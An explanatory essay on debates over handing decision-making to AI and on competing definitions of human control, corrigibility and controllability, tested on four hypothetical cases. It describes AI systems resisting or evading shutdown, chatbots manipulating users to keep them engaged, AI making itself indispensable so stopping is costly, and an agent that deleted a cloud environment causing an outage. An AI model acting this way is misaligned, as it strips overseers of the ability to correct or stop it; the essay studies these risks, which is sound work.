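Writing the software for the next AI model differs from other tasks a company might hand to AI, because an error or a deliberate change could affect whether later models stop when told to. A company that hands over this task might therefore put at risk its ability to take back all the others. Amodei acknowledged this when he wrote that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the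 contributions to its codebase in September. That figure doesn't show who decided what to build or whether anyone checked the work.

### The quarrel without the disputed words

For Chalmers's test, the words to drop here are "control", "handover", "decision-making power" and "free will". The parties could then try two plainer sentences:

1. AI systems should make some important decisions without a person approving each one.
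2. AI systems should have the final say over how society is run, and people should be unable to take it back.

Amodei accepts handing some decisions to AI, as his example of driving a car shows, but rejects letting AI govern. So do his rivals, judging by their products and statements. The phrase "some decision-making power" in the opening of the Axios report is broad enough to cover the position he accepts. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *Being Against Handoverism* by asking what his session with Claude's coding tool is doing if it isn't making decisions. Amodei answered as if he had been accused of wanting AI to govern, which is how many readers would understand a headline about surrendering free will. Mills had encouraged that reading, because the argument she attributed to him and others starts from tasks such as curing diseases and ends with handing over control. Both could still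 be right, because he can want to hand over some decisions without wanting AI to govern.

In early November, Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) described Altman as warning against surrendering "decision-making power" to advanced systems. In the broad sense, that warning would also apply to OpenAI's own products, because a customer surrenders some of this power whenever she lets one of the company's agents choose her flight. Altman presumably meant the power to decide where society is going.

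The phrase "free will" made the confusion worse, because a person can lose political freedom without losing free will. A woman living under a government she can't remove, for example, may still decide for herself whether to marry or change jobs. Amodei could deny the charge about free will without addressing who should distribute an economy's resources.

Parts of the Axios report don't depend on this ambiguity. The employees who thought humanity should "hand over authority" to superintelligent systems seem to have meant something close to the second sentence, although it's unclear from Mills's summary whether people could take the authority back. Amodei's reply gives his own view, but it doesn't rule out that these employees exist or that they influence what Anthropic builds. An outsider can't tell from either text how many of them there are or how much influence they have.

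An old slide, disclosed by lawyers in a court case, caused similar difficulty. It described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In the terms used here, the god has authority over everybody else while the box restricts it, and the phrase leaves unclear which would prevail if they conflicted. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. It gives some idea of how people at the company talked then, but is poor evidence of Amodei's opinion in 2026.

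Amodei's dispute with Altman and Wang was therefore mostly about words, and commercial rivalry gave all three a reason to continue it. Teslo and Alexander disagree about more than words. Alexander would accept the second sentence if the AI were certain to be good, while Teslo thinks people would still lose something that good government could not replace.

### Whether people could take decisions back

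The safety argument for automation is much stronger as a case for handing over tasks and the means of doing them than as a case for giving up the power to reverse that decision. If self-driving cars cause one accident where human drivers cause five, every journey with a human driver is riskier. A law that lets parliament take the cars off the road does almost no harm in years when parliament doesn't use it. A frightened government might use it to ban the cars after one terrible crash, but a country can keep the law and still get nearly all the benefits of automation.

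It is difficult to keep the power to take back control from an AI usable. Suppose a city lets AI run its water supply. In the first year, its 40 engineers could take over in an afternoon. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year and the city doesn't replace them, about five will be left after 20 years, and they may not have touched the controls for a decade. The council could still vote to dismiss the AI, but the city would be unable to run the water supply without it.

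A reader of the forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* uses the term "atrophy" for institutions that still formally exist but lose the competence to take back control. According to the post, people would keep some roles after a handoff. They would help AIs in fields the AIs hadn't mastered, perhaps philosophy or forecasting, and tell the AIs what they value. The AIs would show people proposals and include their feedback. The reader objects that reviewing proposals is not the same as doing all the work. A retired engineer who comments on plans for the water supply may slowly forget how to run a pumping station.

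The city could pay for engineers it doesn't otherwise need and have them run the system by hand for a week each year. That would probably preserve the skill, as long as the system didn't become too complicated for people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years finance, politics and science could become too complicated for people to understand, even if nobody formally replaces democratic government. Voters can't sensibly take back a decision if they can't tell whether it is going wrong.

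Competition might also end the annual week of practice. If a neighbouring city skips it to save money and charges less for water, voters may ask why theirs doesn't. Companies could face similar pressure, as Ball conceded at Harvard.

Alexander's "God" could have a different safeguard, because a fully aligned AI might return power to people whenever they asked. They would then have an advantage over the city, because the AI could teach them to run things again. But their power would depend on the AI still wanting to give it back, and if they had misjudged its motives, they would find out when they could no longer correct the mistake.

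It also matters who can reverse the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw their Claude and GPT models regardless of public opinion. Amodei refers to legitimate democratic processes, and Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Neither company has explained how voters in Kenya, or even California, would take part in that decision.

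### Whether any company has a plan

Connor Williams and Zvi Mowshowitz both think the disavowals leave the main question open, but for different reasons. Williams doesn't believe Amodei. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. The remark about life-critical cases falls far short of that demanding definition, and the passage on distributing resources, as Mills reports it, describes one possibility. Statements by Amodei's colleagues are evidence about the company, but they can't show that he was insincere.

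Mowshowitz finds that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements, but complains that rejecting handover doesn't amount to a plan for avoiding it. He argues that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He writes that AI companies know people don't want a handover but "do not have a better solution".

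The companies have some answers. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. If the training works, it removes one way people could lose the power to take decisions back, which is that the AI resists. It does little about customers who stop checking because checking is slow. Amodei has accepted that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but he didn't specify what they should be, and Anthropic says in its filing that each version of Claude accelerates the next. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control, which sounds closer to Mowshowitz's only alternative. But in the same post, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and doesn't specify the first limit.

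Individual researchers at both companies have gone further than the official statements. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, who joined OpenAI the same year, expects people to lose control on the present path. He has sketched an alternative in which people use AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them from becoming able to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's thresholds could serve as that cap if other companies and governments agreed to them.

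An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" doubts that good intentions will be enough to prevent handoff. He wrote that opposing it in principle is easy, but organisations that hand more over to AI have tended to succeed, so others end up doing the same whatever their original goals. If he is right, Amodei's and Altman's companies could still hand over one decision after another even if both men are sincere.

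Mowshowitz's claim is therefore partly a prediction about competition, which better definitions won't settle. It also depends on what he counts as handover. If handover includes any arrangement in which AI makes most decisions, almost every use of superintelligence qualifies, and the only alternative, by definition, is not to build superintelligence. If handover means losing the power to take decisions back, a company could in principle avoid it, but would have to show that it could still run its research without the AI. Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how much of their research companies have automated. These reports would be more informative if they also recorded when people last did the work themselves.

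## Proposed definitions of control, tested on the same cases

A law against handing the direction of society to AI would have to define what people must not give up. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed at least three definitions that might help, but applying them leads to different conclusions even about a thermostat. One definition is based on people's goals, one on a request to shut down, and one on an operator's ability to intervene.

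### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and "reliably achieve those goals". A goal is one or more states of the world that somebody wants. Winning the lottery doesn't qualify, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating, and neither does having the sun rise, which will happen anyway. Dennett defines control as A's ability to drive B into a chosen state, but Chin and colleagues' definition doesn't require a B. A farmer who can't cook may go hungry even after an excellent harvest, so controlling his fields doesn't give him control over whether he eats.

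Whoever sets the goals is an "entity", which can be a person, a company or even a field of research. The entity's means of achieving them is a "system". Control has four requirements:

1. The entity can set goals and change them. A deadlocked parliament may fail this requirement even though every ministry is still working.
2. The system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A bus company that counts passengers only through its app may cut a route that elderly people use every day.
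3. The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way (Ashby's requisite variety). Unused capacity doesn't count, so a boiler that could heat a room in a blizzard fails if its owner has limited it to half power to save fuel.
4. The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the overall goal. If a delivery driver steals his lorry and all the parcels, he is in control but the company isn't.

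An entity loses some control if any of these fails, though it may keep control at another level. The delivery company, for example, can still deliver most of its parcels after losing one lorry.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose a court's experts can examine ten doubtful photographs a week, and AI makes forgery so easy that 200 arrive each week. The court can no longer reliably establish what happened, although no AI is running the court. In December 2025, an AI agent deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of over 13 hours. Customers lost the use of services they relied on, although the agent wasn't superintelligent and didn't gain any power over them.

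### Shutdown instructability

AI safety researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts correction, including shutdown, and doesn't manipulate people to avoid it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines part of this idea. In its model, an AI acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI responds.

In slightly simplified notation, H = 0 means that she asks, and S = 0 means that the AI shuts down, along with any other AIs it has created. U is the value of the outcome to her, with 0 as a neutral level. U₀ is the value the outcome would have if the AI shut down, and I is the information she has when she decides. The AI is "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

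- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she asks the AI to shut down, it certainly does. The "do" extends this to requests that she would never make in practice.
- **Vigilance:** with probability 1, if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0. She always asks when her information implies that she would be better off without the AI. The AI has to ensure this, so it can't deceive her into keeping it on.
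- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the AI down leaves her no worse off than the neutral level.

Together these guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0, so the AI does her no harm on average. Whenever she would be better off without it, she asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, letting it run is at least as good for her as stopping it. She therefore does at least as well overall as if she always shut it down, and caution ensures that always shutting it down is no worse than neutral.

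Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose a long conversation has a value of 1 for 40% of users and −1 for the other 60%, and stopping has a value of 0 for everyone. If the chatbot is honest and stops on request, the 60% end the conversation, and the average value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If it opens a new window whenever a user tries to leave, the average is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2.

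Another chatbot manipulates people into asking for the opposite of what suits them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops for exactly the right users, so it also scores 0.4, but it is not shutdown instructable. If its users came to care only about being obeyed, it would work against them. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilant users are exactly what an AI needs to remain at least as good as shutdown when people change their minds, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

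The guarantee allows some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while talking its owner into giving it more computing power, as long as she was still better off letting it run. The definition is also hard to apply directly, because checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) objects that this limits the definition's practical use. Carey and Everitt acknowledge the difficulty, and note that developers who knew exactly what she valued could just build an AI to provide it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or training the AI to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

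### The international standard

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a technical specification from two international standards bodies. Under its definition, an AI system is controllable if a controller can step in and affect how it is working. A controller is an "authorized human or another external agent", so it could be another program.

The system must represent its state to the controller well enough to be controlled, and it must accept and execute instructions that change that state. The specification explicitly leaves open who or what is in charge. It treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, a term some researchers use mainly for checks made afterwards.

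The specification also defines the verb "control", but in a sense closer to regulation, as comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting any difference. A system is in an "out of control state" if it is unsafe and cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. "Cost of control" covers the time, energy and other resources that an intervention uses, as well as its side effects.

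### Four cases

The following cases show where the definitions differ:

1. On a mild day, a caretaker means to set an office thermostat to 20 degrees but sets it to 35. The display shows the mistake, but nobody looks at it.
2. An AI runs a dictator's police force. It follows all his orders and shuts down when he tells it to.
3. A benevolent AI gives people nearly everything they ask for but ignores any request to shut down.
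4. An AI runs a country's hospital records and bank payments. It would stop as soon as its operator asked, but the hospitals and banks can't work without it.

| Case | Chin and colleagues: are people in control? | Carey and Everitt: is it shutdown instructable? | ISO/IEC: is it controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with the wrong target | Not of the office's comfort, until somebody notices | No, vigilance fails | Yes |
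| Dictator's AI | The dictator is, most citizens aren't | For the dictator, if he could manage without it; not for citizens | Yes |
| Benevolent AI that won't stop | Largely | No, obedience fails | Not as far as stopping is concerned |
| Stoppable AI that hospitals and banks need | Yes, while it works | No, caution fails | Yes, at a high cost |

In the thermostat case, the definitions differ on whether being able to intervene is enough. The thermostat meets both of the standard's conditions because its display and dial work, but the other two definitions also depend on what people do with the display and dial. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a fatal example from a station near Boston in February 2026, where a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Anyone there could have stopped the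 escalator, so it was controllable in roughly the standard's sense throughout. In the office, under the other two definitions, the caretaker regains control as soon as she feels the heat and turns the dial, though the thermostat works no better than before.

By all three definitions, the dictator has what he needs to direct the AI. But by Chin and colleagues' definition, his control gives the citizens none, and Carey and Everitt's definition applies only to a particular person dealing with the AI. If that person is a citizen, the AI fails on obedience because it ignores her request to stop. If it is the dictator, the guarantee covers only what is good for him, and the AI may still fail on caution if the AI police are all that keeps a crowd out of his palace. The standard's word "authorized" doesn't help the citizen either, because the dictator decides who is authorised.

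The benevolent AI fails Carey and Everitt's test even if nobody ever asks it to stop, because obedience in their sense also covers requests that people could have made but didn't. A weaker version in their paper counts only the requests people actually make, and an AI that people were always right to leave running could pass it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a proof that an AI can benefit people without being corrigible, or the reverse, so the case is logically possible. Aguirre's five properties include the ability to shut the system down, so they would also rule this AI out.

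Chin and colleagues' definition is harder to apply here. It requires only that people can set and achieve their own goals, not that they control AI systems. Chin and colleagues count an AI that nobody can turn off as one way of losing the ability to change goals. But their definition covers only attainable goals, and living without the AI is no longer attainable if the AI has made it impossible. Failing to achieve that goal would then not count as a loss of control, even though the AI removed the option. Chin and colleagues could reply that being unable to set goals in one area is a partial loss of control, since they say this about deadlocked governments. By that reasoning, people would control most of their lives but not whether the AI stays.

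For the hospitals and banks, suppose the AI is worth 10 to the country while it runs and −100 if it stops. The operator is right never to ask it to stop, so vigilance holds, and the AI would obey if she did ask. But caution fails because the value if it stops is below 0. Carey and Everitt included the caution condition because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the hospitals and banks kept enough trained staff and paper records to raise the value of stopping from −100 to 1, the same AI would pass without any change to its code.

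The verdict also depends on what "shut down" means. Carey and Everitt point out that simply switching off an AI that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that the AI should ideally return control to people responsibly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the shutdown behaviour people want may vary between them. Surgeons might want an AI to finish an operation before it stops. But somebody has to judge whether the exception applies, and if the AI does, its obedience depends on its judgement.

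The verdict is more favourable under Chin and colleagues' definition while the AI works, because people are getting what they want. But Chin and colleagues also recommend a fallback plan for any organisation that depends on AI. The payments company Klarna cut its workforce too far after giving much of its customer service to AI, and later resumed hiring. A hospital would have much less time to recruit during a shutdown. Chin and colleagues also warn that many organisations could lose control at once. In 2025, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

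A stop can also affect more people than intended. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who were using one of them. It finished restoring access on 1 July. The intervention worked, as the standard requires, but the order alone gives little idea of the disruption it caused.

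### One broad definition or several narrow terms

Chin and colleagues want a broad definition because people use AI in every area of life, and a definition designed for a petrochemical plant doesn't fit a national economy. A broad definition also lets them count indirect influence as control, as when a company steers its drivers with bonuses. Two theorists they discuss, Watson and Brezovec, deny that outsiders can control a political system and recommend shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues would call much of that control, and they say the disagreement is partly about framing.

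One objection to defining control as "setting and getting goals" is that the definition is broad enough to cover power in general. Chin and colleagues themselves observe that greater wealth expands the goals a person can plausibly pursue. A bookshop that loses its customers to a cheaper rival can no longer achieve its goal of staying open. If the rival is cheaper because it uses AI, then by this definition the bookshop has lost control because of AI. A ministry that used the definition to count incidents would have to list the bookshop's bankruptcy alongside escaped AI agents.

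Control under this definition differs from power in one respect, because it depends on what someone sets out to do and not only on how much they could bring about. In Chin and colleagues' formal version, an entity is in control if every goal it sets is plausible and it has an adequate system for achieving each one. A pensioner with a spade who wants a tidy garden is therefore in control, while an emperor with ten armies who wants to conquer the world may not be.

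That answers the objection but creates a worse problem, because people could stay in control by wanting less. If AI systems gradually took over public life and people came to want only good meals and interesting hobbies, those people would achieve all their goals. Chin and colleagues count it as a loss of control when new goals no longer serve a person's higher ones, such as living in a self-governing country. This helps only while somebody still has the higher goals. The grandchildren of people who gave up on self-government might be fully in control by this definition, even though it is meant to help humanity keep control.

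Narrow terms are easier to test. An engineer can check whether a system reports its state and carries out instructions. Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goals, so two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. It would also be hard to get everyone to adopt a single definition. The ISO/IEC specification notes that another ISO/IEC document uses "control" in two senses, and that a third uses it for an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities.

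Perez provides some evidence that separate terms matter in practice. He had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213, and found that nobody had stopped the AI in about 80% of them. When a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked legal authority or something else institutional in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. "People lost control" could describe either kind of failure, even though the first calls for a new law and the second for better engineering. The exact figures are uncertain because whether somebody could have stopped an AI is a matter of judgement.

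People may mistake a narrow term for the whole subject. Three of the four cases clearly pass under the ISO/IEC definition, including the dictator's police. A regulator who checked nothing else would miss the overheated office, the citizens and the hospitals' dependence. Carey and Everitt's definition covers more of these problems, but only because it includes what is good for a particular person, which makes it harder to test.

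Laws and contracts would therefore work better with several narrow requirements, and the people drafting them could use Chin and colleagues' four requirements to check for omissions. A hospital's contract for an AI system could name the staff who may stop it, set a time within which it must stop, and require the hospital to practise working without it for a day each year. An inspector could check all three. The hospital would still have to decide who sets the AI's targets and whether patients have any say in them.
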